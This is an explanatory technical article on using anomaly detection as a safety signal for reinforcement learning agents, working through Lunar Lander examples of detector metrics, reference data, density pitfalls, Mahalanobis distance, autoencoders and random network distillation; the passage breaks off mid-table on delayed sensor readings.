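# Anomaly detection as a safety signal for reinforcement learning agents

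## Why an unusual situation can warn a learning agent of danger

Anomaly detection finds data that differ markedly from normal data. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding the results. Researchers who combine the two want a safety signal, a number that rises when the agent meets conditions unlike those in its training, early enough for the agent to slow down, stop or hand over control. Müller, Illium and colleagues observed in 2022 that anomaly detection had been studied less in reinforcement learning than in images, audio or text, although an agent that acts on anomalous data can create a hazard.

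### A simulated lunar lander

*Lunar Lander* is a standard practice problem in Gymnasium, a software library of simulated environments. Its documentation page describes a small craft that starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad. At each time step, the agent receives the *state* as eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the speed of rotation, and two that show whether each leg touches the ground. The agent picks one of four *actions*: fire the left engine, the right engine, the main engine, or none. The simulator returns the next state and a *reward*. The reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and it falls as the craft tilts. Each step of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points. A safe landing adds 100 points, and a crash subtracts 100. Each flight is one *episode*, and an episode that totals 200 points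 counts as a solution.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. Its *trajectory* is the record of a flight, with every state, action and reward in order. Training adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward over the whole flight, with later rewards counting for less. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this *discounted return* from time step *t* as

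$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

where *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, trained a lander with γ = 0.99. At that setting a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its face value. Their agent trained for 210,000 steps and then averaged about 230 points over 30 flights.

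You can't tell from that average how many of the 30 flights ended in a crash, because a crash is just one of many terms in the total. A *cost* is a separate signal that marks only harm. For the lander, it would be 1 at the moment of a crash and 0 at every other step. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant of the same environment, comes close to this by splitting the reward into four numbers, the first of which records only the crash or the safe landing. With such a signal, a designer can require that crashes stay below some rate, no matter how much fuel a riskier descent would save. But somebody has to specify the signal, and the agent has to experience some harm to learn from it, and neither can be safely assumed outside a simulator.

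### Fitting a model to normal data alone

Engineers seldom have enough examples of danger to train an ordinary classifier to tell safe situations from dangerous ones. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that some cases are too expensive or dangerous to collect, others occur too rarely, and engineers may be unable to anticipate the rest. According to *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), there are often no examples of anomalies for a model to learn from. Engineers can crash a simulated lander ten thousand times for the price of electricity, but they can't do this with a real one. A classifier trained on crashes in high wind may also be of little use when an engine valve sticks.

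An anomaly detector avoids the problem by learning from one class only. It fits a description to *reference data*, which its designers accept as normal. Mittag and colleagues used thirty flights by the trained lander. The detector then gives every new input an *anomaly score*, which rises as the input becomes less like the reference data. Suppose the craft's tilt in the reference flights averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. A crude detector could score each state by its distance from that average in standard deviations, so a tilt of 0.4 radians would score 4. If the designer sets the alarm *threshold* at 3, that tilt triggers an alarm.

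An input beyond the threshold is an *anomaly*. Much of the literature uses the term *out-of-distribution* instead, meaning that the input is unlikely to have come from the process that produced the reference data. The input can be a single state, a transition (a state, an action and the state that follows), a whole trajectory or even a policy, and researchers disagree about which of these should define normal. The choice matters even in the lander example, where a detector that checks only tilt will miss an upright craft that is falling too fast.

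### From deviation to risk

A score of 4 measures how far the tilt is from its average, but risk depends on how likely a crash is and how bad it would be, and the score measures neither. The European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The two are usually multiplied. A 2% chance of losing a craft worth $100,000 is an expected loss of $2,000, while a 20% chance of bending a leg that costs $1,000 to repair is an expected loss of $200. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mapped 72 papers on safe learning and found no general definition of risk. Researchers had represented it through cost functions, constraints, error states or a count of failed landings, depending on the problem.

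Using an anomaly score as a safety signal rests on the hypothesis that a policy is reliable only in the region where it was trained. If so, distance from that region can stand in for risk when no cost signal is available. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues argue that agents often behave unpredictably far from their training environment, which may result in lost performance, a safety violation or a catastrophic failure. The score is practical because it needs only normal data, which any working agent produces in quantity.

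The hypothesis makes two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that unusual inputs make the policy unreliable. There is a statistical reason to expect this, since training constrains a neural network's output mainly near the examples it has learned from. Sedlmeier and colleagues draw on an earlier result that a network's *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of its uncertainty that more data would remove, is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. They also show the effect in a modified lunar lander, where agents trained with the landing pad in the upper left of the screen. The agents' return fell as the researchers moved the pad in five stages towards the lower right. This is evidence that the policy became unreliable, but it doesn't establish danger, because return also includes fuel and the quality of the approach.

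The other claim, that unreliable actions cause harm, does not always hold. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the counterexample of a delivery drone whose vision system may fail to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed or a nearby tree. Missing the bird is much less likely to lead to a collision. Altitude matters in a similar way for the lander, which has time to correct a wrong engine burst near the top of the screen but not just above the ground.

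Some elementary probability shows how the claims interact. Write *U* for an unusual situation, *E* for an error by the policy and *H* for harm. If harm follows only from errors, then

$$P(H \mid U) = P(E \mid U) \times P(H \mid E, U)$$

and the same holds for familiar situations. Take some invented figures. The policy errs in 60% of unusual situations, but these mostly arise at high altitude, where 5% of errors end in a crash. The risk of a crash is then 3%. In familiar situations, which include every touchdown, the policy errs only 10% of the time, but 40% of those errors end in a crash, for a risk of 4%. The policy is six times as error-prone in unusual situations and still safer there. For an alarm to be informative, harm has to be more probable above the threshold than below it. To use the score as a graded measure of risk, a designer needs something stronger: expected harm must rise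 with the score across its whole range. Whether either condition holds is an empirical matter, and *Can you trust your Agent?* reports experiments in which harmless and potentially unsafe anomalies were hard to tell apart.

### Why an agent differs from an image classifier

Most anomaly detection methods were developed for image classifiers, whose errors don't affect the next image they receive. An agent's actions, however, help determine its next inputs. If the lander fires the wrong side engine, it tilts, and the policy must then act from the tilted state. When that state is further from the training data, the policy is more likely to make another error, and a small deviation can grow over a flight.

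The agent's inputs are also correlated over time. Sinha and colleagues note that a car's perception model typically learns from shuffled images of many trips in all weathers, whereas on any one trip the car will probably meet a single kind of weather. An error may be tolerable in a few isolated frames but not in fifty consecutive ones, and a test on independent images cannot measure the difference. The agent's own actions can also take it out of distribution. If a drone's models come from slow, cautious flights, they will be dangerously inaccurate when it starts to fly aggressively. The drone can, however, choose to avoid hard manoeuvres for which it has little data.

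Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) warn in *GalilAI* that an agent may overlook a change in its environment if its policy never leads it to the part that changed. For example, a lander with a dead right engine produces ordinary data until the agent tries to fire that engine. Other faults leave every state looking normal. Mittag and colleagues include one in which the recorded sensor readings lag several steps behind the true state. Each reading is a state that the lander really passed through, so a detector can find the fault only by comparing readings with earlier states or actions.

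### Origins

The idea predates modern deep learning. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes a neural network that steered a test vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. The network learned by imitating a human driver, not by reinforcement learning, but the safety problem was the same: knowing when to trust its actions. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs and trained them to reproduce the input image. Because the network had few internal units, it could encode only features common in the training images, such as lane markings and road edges, and it reconstructed unfamiliar roads badly. The reconstruction error was 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the original image and its copy. Over a quarter of a mile that began as a one-lane road and became a two-lane street, Pomerleau compared this error with the difference between the network's steering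 and a person's, and found a correlation of 0.92. The vehicle drove faster when the error was low, and the system chose between networks trained for different kinds of road by picking the one with the smallest error. The result supports the claim that unfamiliar inputs lead to bad actions, but only on one stretch of road and with a deliberately small network. It does not show how often bad steering would have caused an accident.

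Almost three decades later, the idea became part of a research agenda. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) compared future machine-learning systems with nuclear power plants and air traffic control, and called for anomaly detectors that warn human operators of potential hazards. Such detectors would have to catch most anomalies and raise few false alarms, because operators who hear too many stop responding. They also proposed that an alarm should trigger a fail-safe policy and flag the case for a person. They made this proposal when discussing malicious users, who have reason to try novel strategies, but it applies to accidents too. They also asked for work on separating possible hazards from negligible nuisances, which implies that not every anomaly is dangerous.

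### Measuring a detector

A short invented flight is enough to define the three common measures. A fault begins at step 6, and the alarm threshold is 55.

| Step | Condition | Anomaly score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 10 | No |
| 2 | Normal | 30 | No |
| 3 | Normal | 60 | Yes |
| 4 | Normal | 20 | No |
| 5 | Normal | 40 | No |
| 6 | Fault begins | 25 | No |
| 7 | Fault | 50 | No |
| 8 | Fault | 70 | Yes |
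| 9 | Fault | 80 | Yes |
| 10 | Fault | 90 | Yes |

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Five faulty steps and five normal steps make 25 pairs. The faulty step scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and the maximum of 1 means that every anomalous input scores higher than every normal one. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

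The *false-alarm rate* depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 55, one of the five normal steps raises an alarm, so the rate is 20% of normal steps. The rate per episode, which is the share of harmless flights with at least one alarm, can be very different. If a detector raised false alarms independently on 1% of normal steps, more than 99% of harmless 500-step flights would contain at least one. The real share would usually be lower because scores within a flight tend to move together, but a false-alarm rate is still hard to interpret unless it is labeled as per step or per episode.

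*Detection delay* is the number of steps from the start of an anomaly to the next alarm. The fault starts at step 6 and the alarm comes at step 8, so the delay is two steps. The false alarm at step 3 does not count as early detection. Whether two steps is fast enough depends on how soon the fault can do damage, which none of the three measures accounts for. A detector scores the same whether it catches a harmless anomaly or the start of a crash. In use, the consequences of errors differ. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a missed anomaly may let a hazardous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore the detector.

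## Choosing what counts as normal

Once designers freeze a trained agent's policy, they can use a fixed standard for what counts as normal, whereas the reference data keep changing while an agent is still learning. They have to choose that standard before they can compute any anomaly score. For an image classifier, they could call anything outside the classes it learned out-of-distribution. An agent has no list of classes, and as Haider and colleagues point out, it has no single correct action to check against either, because several different policies can be equally good at the same task.

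### Why a situation can be unfamiliar

*Can you trust your Agent?* distinguishes three reasons an agent may be unprepared for a situation. The environment may have changed since training, as when a lander meets stronger gravity. The agent may have explored too little. For example, a lander that learned early to come straight down may never have visited the lower corners of the screen, even though the simulator has not changed. Or the agent may have met the situation in training and still be unable to handle it, because its network was too small or because later training overwrote what it had learned.

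Hodge and colleagues give parallel examples for a car's traffic-sign detector built for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which its engineers undertake to show that it is safe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain but appears in too few training images. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and those settings worked poorly for that sign.

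A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one. It will probably not flag a sign that is common in the training images but that the model never learned. To catch that case, designers have to define normal by what the policy can handle. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) does this by describing abnormal states as those beyond the scope of the policy. This definition is closer to what a safety signal needs but harder to check. An engineer can look up whether a lander's state occurred in training, but needs test flights to find out whether the policy can handle it.

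*Can you trust your Agent?* concentrates on changed environments. Designers could in principle find the gaps left by poor exploration or poor learning by testing more thoroughly in the training environment, but such testing can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet.

### What makes two situations alike

The strictest rule counts a situation as normal only if the agent met it in training. This appeals to safety engineers because they already know how the agent behaved in those situations. But six of the lander's eight state variables are continuous, so it will almost never be in exactly the same state twice, and the detector would raise an alarm at nearly every step. A usable detector needs some measure of similarity, and *Can you trust your Agent?* sets out seven ways to define one.

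The simplest is the distance between two states *s* and *s′*, each a list of *M* numbers:

$$d(s, s') = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{M} |s_i - s'_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 2 this is straight-line distance. It catches extreme states, such as a steep tilt, but misses any fault that leaves each state looking normal. The distance also depends on units. If the designer records tilt in degrees, a difference of 0.1 radians becomes 5.7 and outweighs the other variables.

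Adding up these distances step by step gives a measure for whole trajectories, which can detect an odd sequence of ordinary states. But it handles timing badly. Suppose a reference flight passes through heights of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 metres. A flight that makes the same descent one step late, at 10, 10, 8, 6 and 4 metres, is a total of 8 metres away from the reference, and so is an erratic flight at 10, 6, 8, 2 and 4 metres. A path with the right shape in a slightly different place can also score as less similar to the reference than a nearby path with a very different shape.

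Designers can also model the process that produced the data. If the process is simple, they can fit a bell curve to the states and treat low density under the curve as a sign of an anomaly. For most agents they need something more flexible, such as a neural network *f* that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The score is then the size of its error:

$$d\big(f(s_t, a_t),\; s_{t+1}\big)$$

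This measure catches a dead side engine as soon as the agent tries to fire it, because the craft fails to rotate as predicted. It can miss an unusual state if the physics is normal. A lander that starts upside down obeys the same equations as any other, so a network that has learned them well will predict every step correctly until the crash. The paper's robot-arm tests fit this account, since comparing single states worked better when a box started near the table's edge, and predicting transitions worked better when the box was twenty times heavier.

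Haider and colleagues define out-of-distribution by changes in the transition process. They expect a detector to raise no alarm after a minor change, since any policy should perform as before, and to raise one after a severe change, which should hurt performance. They concede that this may oversimplify, and it leaves moderate changes without a clear label. The definition also comes close to assuming that severe changes make the policy unreliable, which is part of what has to be shown for a safety signal. If designers grade severity by lost reward, they can't then count the policy's unreliability under severe changes as a finding.

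Some changes affect only one parameter of the process, such as friction or gravity. Designers can treat that parameter as a *context* variable and declare a range of its values normal, say gravity within 10% of its training value. An alarm then means that the parameter has left its range, but this works only for parameters the designers listed. The agent often can't observe these parameters directly and has to infer them, for example by estimating a box's mass from the way it moves.

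A more ambitious approach is to compare observations by meaning. A camera-guided lander could then distinguish a rock from a dark patch of soil even when their pixels nearly match, and ignore a change of lighting that alters every pixel. *Can you trust your Agent?* reports no universal method for measuring similarity of meaning, because what matters in a scene depends on the task.

Designers can also compare states by value, treating two states as alike if the agent can expect a similar discounted return from each. A change that doesn't affect expected return then raises no alarm. However, rewards are usually unavailable after deployment. Designers could use the return estimates the agent learned in training, but those may be wrong in the unfamiliar states that the detector is meant to find. States with equal value can also differ in risk. For example, an even chance of gaining or losing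 100 points has the same expected value as a certain zero.

Finally, designers can treat one task as normal and other tasks as anomalous. A robot arm that throws boxes passes through very different states from one that picks them up, even though the arm, table and boxes are the same. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly infers a reward function from normal behaviour and uses it to define what is normal. This kind of detector is well suited to detecting an agent that pursues the wrong goal, but less useful when an agent with the right goal has a failing engine.

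### Faulty readings and changed physics

All these measures work on what the agent observes, which may differ from the true state. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates two sorts of anomaly. A *sensory* anomaly, such as a smudge on a robot's camera lens, changes the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of each next state given the current state and action. A *semantic* anomaly, such as a change in gravity, alters the dynamics.

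In their test environments, the same kind of noise can produce either sort of anomaly, depending on when the researchers add it. If they add it after the simulator has computed the next state, only the agent's reading is wrong. If they add it before, the simulator computes the next state from the altered one, so the simulated machine itself moves differently.

The word "semantic" comes from work on classifiers, where a semantic shift is a change in the labels, and it has little to do with the similarity of meaning described above. The scope of "out-of-distribution" also varies. Haider and colleagues reserve it for semantic anomalies and treat sensor noise as a separate, better-understood problem, while Nasvytis and colleagues use *generalized out-of-distribution detection* to cover both. Their example is a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where the ice both disturbs the camera images and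 makes the road slippery.

The broader usage suits a safety signal better, because a car can crash from misreading the road as well as from losing its grip. The distinction still matters after the alarm, because a second camera helps with a smudged lens but not with an icy road. A single score may not show which problem the agent has. If a lander's model predicts a falling speed of 0.3 metres per second and the instrument reads 0.5, gravity may have increased or the instrument may be reading 0.2 too high.

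### Sources of reference data

The agent's training log is usually the largest source of data and covers the widest range of states, but it also contains many failures. For example, a lander crashes repeatedly in its early flights, so a detector fitted to those flights will treat crashing as fairly normal.

Haider and colleagues instead run the trained policy and record what it does. The resulting data show the agent at its most competent but leave out states that it learned to recover from during training and now seldom enters. The detector may therefore raise an alarm over a tilt that the policy could easily correct.

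Designers without access to the training process can use demonstrations by trusted people or agents to define normal behavior. The detector in *OIL-AD* (2024) learns from recorded decisions, without access to the reward signal, a model of the environment or the environment itself. It treats a sequence of decisions as anomalous if the agent has a different goal from other agents or if the sequence contains unexpected events. However, demonstrations may show only one way of doing a task. If every expert approaches the landing pad from the left, a safe approach from the right will look anomalous.

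Designers can also filter the training data, which changes what the detector measures. Kweider, Abou Kassem and Sandouk (2024), in *Anomalous State Sequence Modeling to Enhance Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, kept only simulator sequences that had passed checks for collisions, damage and early termination. Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 training flights end in a crash. The craft approaches the ground fast in 150 flights, and 140 of those crash. A fast approach occurs in 15% of all flights, but in only 10 of the 800 flights (1.25%) that remain after the designer removes the crashes. A detector fitted to the remaining flights will give a fast approach a much higher anomaly score than one fitted to the full log.

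The detector itself receives no safety labels, but its high score for a fast approach now depends on the labels used to filter the data. It flags whatever is unlike the safe data, rather than whatever is unlike the full log. This is an improvement if the aim is to avoid crashes, but it gives up some of the independence that made anomaly detection attractive, because somebody has to define harm and observe it while collecting the data. The filter removes only the harms that person has defined, and the ten fast approaches that ended well stay in the data as examples of safe flying.

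Filtering the data also makes comparisons with other methods harder to interpret. If a detector fitted only to safe flights beats a method that had no labels, the labels used for filtering may explain the difference. A classifier trained on both the safe flights and the crashes would be a fairer comparison, though the detector might still do better on dangers that the simulator never produced.

### Faults and gaps in the data

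Hodge and colleagues note that detectors that learn a boundary around normal data need that data to be clean and complete. Unclean data and incomplete data cause different kinds of errors.

Faults in the reference data mostly lead to missed alarms. The crude tilt detector has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, so a tilt of 0.4 scores 4, well over the threshold of 3. If the tilt sensor sometimes sticks at 1 radian and this fault produces 5% of the reference readings, the mean rises to 0.05 and the standard deviation to about 0.24. A tilt of 0.4 then scores only 1.5 and raises no alarm, though the stuck reading still scores 4.0. If the fault produces 10% of the readings, even the stuck reading scores 2.9 and passes as normal.

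Some methods, such as the Bayesian approach in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tolerate a small portion of anomalies among the reference trajectories. But Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detection algorithms in which wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced performance, and the effects were unsystematic and hard to predict. Those algorithms used labeled data, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents.

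Gaps in the reference data can instead cause false alarms. If the reference flights contain no aborted landing, the detector will probably raise an alarm when the lander breaks off a bad approach and climbs away, even though this manoeuvre keeps the craft safe. Hodge and colleagues discuss filling such gaps with artificial examples, but the model that generates them limits their quality.

Repairing both defects at once is difficult. A designer who deletes the most extreme 1% of the reference data will remove some faults, and probably some aborted landings with them. Somebody has to inspect the cases to tell the two apart, which amounts to labeling them.

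### Density depends on coordinates

Even if the designers solve all these problems and know the exact probability distribution behind a clean and unlimited set of reference data, that doesn't settle which situations are least likely and so would naturally count as anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*.

The difficulty arises with continuous quantities. The probability that a craft lands at exactly 0.5 metres per second is zero, so detectors use *density*, which is probability per unit of whatever the designers measure. Suppose a 2-kilogram craft always lands at a speed *v* between 0 and 2 metres per second, with density

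$$p(v) = \frac{1 + v}{4}$$

Its kinetic energy in joules is then simply *v*². Speed and energy carry the same information here, since either can be calculated from the other. Compare a gentle landing with a hard one, taking a band of 0.05 metres per second on each side:

| Landing speed (m/s) | Probability of the band | Width in speed | Density per m/s | Width in energy (J) | Density per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
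| 0.5 | 3.75% | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 6.25% | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.3 | 0.208 |

The probabilities stay the same, but squaring stretches the band around the hard landing to three times the width of the other, which thins out its density. Measured by speed, the gentle landing has the lower density and looks more anomalous. Measured by energy, the hard landing does. The general rule for an invertible change of coordinates *z* = *g*(*x*) is

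$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}$$

where *g′*(*x*) is the local rate of stretching. Here it equals 2*v*, so the density per joule is (1 + *v*)/(8*v*).

If the designers record speed, a detector that flags the 5% of landings with the lowest density will therefore flag the softest ones, with speeds below 0.18 metres per second. If they record energy, it will flag the hardest ones, with speeds above 1.93 metres per second. This happens even when the detector uses the exact distribution in both cases. If the designers record each landing's percentile rank instead, every value has a density of 1 and no landing stands out.

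Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can give the points almost any pattern of densities. With two or more variables, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting the data to a standard bell curve first, as some methods do, does not prevent this.

Designers rarely choose such contrived coordinates on purpose, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, but ordinary inputs have already passed through arbitrary transformations, such as the tuning of a camera's colour response. In the lander example, speed and energy are both sensible coordinates. A stronger objection to the result is that its proof assumes every possible situation has some positive density. A landing at 50 metres per second lies outside the reference distribution whether one measures speed or energy.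 The result matters most for situations that are unusual but possible, though even a little noise in real data makes those harder to distinguish from impossible ones.

Prediction error also depends on the choice of coordinates. If a model predicts landing speeds of 0.4 and 1.4 and the true speeds are 0.5 and 1.5, the two errors are equal when measured as speed, but they are 0.09 and 0.29 joules when measured as energy. Sorting the landings into bins and counting them gives probabilities that stay the same when the coordinates change, but only because someone has chosen the bin boundaries.

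Le Lan and Dinh recommend making such assumptions explicit. One way is to divide the normal density by a *background* density, which is a guess about where anomalies are likely to fall. The stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels out, so the ratio is the same for speed and for energy. A low ratio marks an anomaly. If the background is uniform over speed, at 0.5 per metre per second, the gentle landing has a ratio of 0.75 and the hard one 1.25, so the gentle landing is more suspicious. If the designers instead base the background on the speeds of past crashes, with an invented density of *v*/2, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.83, and the hard landing is more suspicious. This second background uses the crash records as safety labels.

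Even with a ratio, what counts as normal depends on the representation the designers choose. The cancellation works only for changes of coordinates that preserve all the information, so it cannot make up for a variable, such as tilt, that the designers left out.

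## Computing an anomaly score

The crude tilt detector scores one variable at a time, so it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. In a normal descent, the lander falls fast when it is high and slows down near the ground. Suppose height and falling speed have a correlation of 0.9 in the reference flights, and the designers standardise both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A craft at (1.5, 1.5) is high and fast, which is common in the reference flights, while a craft at (1.5, −1.5) is high and slow, which almost never happens. Scoring each coordinate separately doesn't distinguish the two points, and neither does their straight-line distance from the average, which is about 2.1 for both.

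### Mahalanobis distance

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account. Designers compute the mean μ of the reference data and the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each variable varies and how much each pair varies together. The squared distance of a new input *x* is

$$d^2(x) = (x - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

For two standardised variables *x* and *y* with correlation ρ, this becomes

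$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The high, fast craft has a squared distance of (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19, or about 2.4. For the high, slow craft it is (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19, or 45. If the reference data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. About 31% of normal points then lie further out than the fast craft, and about one in six billion lie further out than the slow one.

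The score still measures only rarity. A low, fast craft at (−1.5, 1.5) also scores 45, even though it may be about to crash and the high, slow craft is only wasting fuel.

The formula becomes unstable when two variables nearly duplicate each other. At a correlation of 0.999, the point (0.1, −0.1) scores 20, even though each variable is only a tenth of a standard deviation from its mean. Mittag and colleagues guard against this by adding a small constant λ to each variance in Σ. With λ = 0.1, the same point scores about 0.2. The choice of λ therefore also affects how far a point must depart from the correlation to get a high score.

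Zhang and colleagues apply the distance inside the policy's network. Their agents play Atari video games, where the raw state is an image. They take the 512 numbers in the network's last layer before the output and compress them to 50 features *f*(*s*), keeping the directions in which the data vary most. They then fit a separate mean and covariance for each action *c* that the policy chose, and score a state by its distance to the nearest group:

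$$M(s) = \min_c \; (f(s) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma_c^{-1} (f(s) - \mu_c)$$

With 50 features, 5% of points from a bell curve have a squared distance above about 67.5, which makes this a natural threshold. Because the score is the smallest of several distances, the false-alarm rate per state should be at most 5% if the bell-curve assumption holds. The features capture the aspects of an image that matter to the policy's choice of action, which suits a safety signal. However, a change in the image that doesn't affect those features won't change the score.

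A *robust* version keeps faults in the reference data from distorting the mean and covariance. The minimum covariance determinant method searches for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most tightly packed subset, and computes μ and Σ from it alone. When the tilt sensor stuck at 1 radian in 10% of its readings, the ordinary mean and standard deviation gave the stuck reading a score of only 2.9. The tightest 90% of the readings contain no stuck ones, so their mean is 0, their standard deviation is 0.1, and the stuck reading scores 10. The method also discards rare but legitimate manoeuvres.

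Zhang and colleagues found that the robust version often did better even on clean reference data. They mixed normal frames from *Breakout* with an equal number from another game, *Asterix*. The ordinary distance classified 50.4% correctly and the robust one 90.6%. A detector that never raised an alarm would get 50%, so almost all the ordinary distances probably fell below the threshold. The robust covariance is computed from tightly packed data, so it may be smaller, which would make every distance larger. Some of the improvement may therefore come from where the threshold fell rather than from a better ranking of the frames. Neither version could tell *Space Invaders* frames from normal ones for a policy trained on *Asterix*.

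### Nearest neighbours and density

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that data form a single cloud around an average, but some reference data don't. Suppose six reference flights pass a tall rock, three on the left at −1.1, −1.0 and −0.9 metres and three on the right at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. The average position is 0, in the middle of the rock, and a craft there gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis score.

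A *nearest-neighbour* detector stores the reference data and scores a new input by its distance to the closest stored points. *Kernel density estimation* places a small bump on every stored point and adds up the bumps:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of stored points, *d* the number of variables, *K* the shape of the bump (usually a bell curve) and *h* its width. The anomaly score is −log *p̂*(*x*), which is high where the density is low. The two methods make no assumption about the overall shape of the data, but the width *h* matters a great deal:

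| Measure | Craft at 0 m, heading for the rock | Craft at 1.05 m, on a usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 1.1 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Density, *h* = 0.1 m | almost 0 | 1.39 |
| Density, *h* = 1 m | 0.242 | 0.223 |

The nearest-neighbour distance and the narrow bumps both pick out the craft heading for the rock. With bumps a metre wide, the two groups merge, and the estimated density along the route is highest at the rock.

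More variables make the problem worse. Dividing each of the lander's eight variables into ten levels gives 100 million cells, while thirty flights of at most 500 steps provide no more than 15,000 states. Most cells are empty whether they are dangerous or not, so designers have to select a subset of the variables or compress them before estimating a density.

Density-based scores can also be misleading when a normal part of the task is rare. In two of Haider and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, the robot moves briefly from its starting position and then stays in a stable one. Few of the reference states come from that brief movement, so its density is low, and density-based detectors gave it higher anomaly scores than the disturbances introduced later. With minor disturbances to a cart that balances a pole, a bell-curve density had an AUROC of 0.27, well below chance.

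### Errors in copying

An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks. The encoder *f* compresses the input into a few numbers, and the decoder *g* tries to rebuild the input from them. Designers train both on reference data, and the score is the reconstruction error:

$$\| x - g(f(x)) \|^2$$

Pomerleau's steering network used the same principle. Kweider and colleagues apply it to sequences of states, with a transformer (a network design that handles sequences well) as the autoencoder.

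The height and speed example shows how reconstruction error works and how it fails. If the encoder of a linear autoencoder may keep only one number, the best choice is the position along the diagonal where height equals speed, because the reference data lie close to that line. The decoder then rebuilds (1.5, 1.5) perfectly but turns (1.5, −1.5) into (0, 0), an error of 4.5. It also rebuilds (6, 6) with zero error, though no reference flight comes near six standard deviations on either variable. The Mahalanobis distance gives that point a score of about 38. Mittag and colleagues warn that flexible autoencoders can rebuild some anomalous inputs too well, and that designers should not read the error as a probability.

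*Random network distillation* (RND) replaces the task of copying the input with an arbitrary task. Designers create a *target* network *f* with random weights and never train it. They then train a second network *g*, the *predictor*, to reproduce the target's output on the reference data. The score is the difference between them:

$$\| g(x) - f(x) \|^2$$

The target's output has no meaning. It serves only as something to learn, and the predictor has learned it only where it had data.

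In a one-variable example, the target could be sin(3*x), where *x* is the tilt in radians, and the predictor could be a straight line. If the reference tilts lie within 0.1 of zero, the line 3*x* matches the target almost exactly, with a squared error of at most 0.00002. At a tilt of 1 radian, the line gives 3 and the target gives 0.14, so the score is about 8.2. But if the predictor were also a sine curve, it could recover the target exactly from the same data, and the score would be zero at every tilt. RND therefore depends on a predictor that can learn the reference data without reproducing the target everywhere. It also depends on the scale of the inputs, since a variable with tiny values barely changes either network's output.

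RND's target always gives the same output for the same input, so unpredictable weather doesn't prevent the predictor from learning to match it, as it can with methods that predict the agent's surroundings. Researchers also use the prediction error as a reward for exploration.

### Ordinary readings at the wrong time

Any of these detectors, if fitted to single states, always gives the same state the same score. It therefore misses the delayed readings that Mittag and colleagues tested, which lagged by up to ten steps.

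In a simplified lander example, the falling speed rises by 1 metre per second at each step with the main engine off and drops by 1 with the engine on. From step 3 onwards, the lander's instrument lags by two steps.

| Step | True speed | Main engine | Reading | Next reading predicted | Next reading received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Off | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Off | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | On | 2 | 1 | 3 |
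| 4 | 3 | On | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | Off | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | Off | 3 | 4 | 2 |

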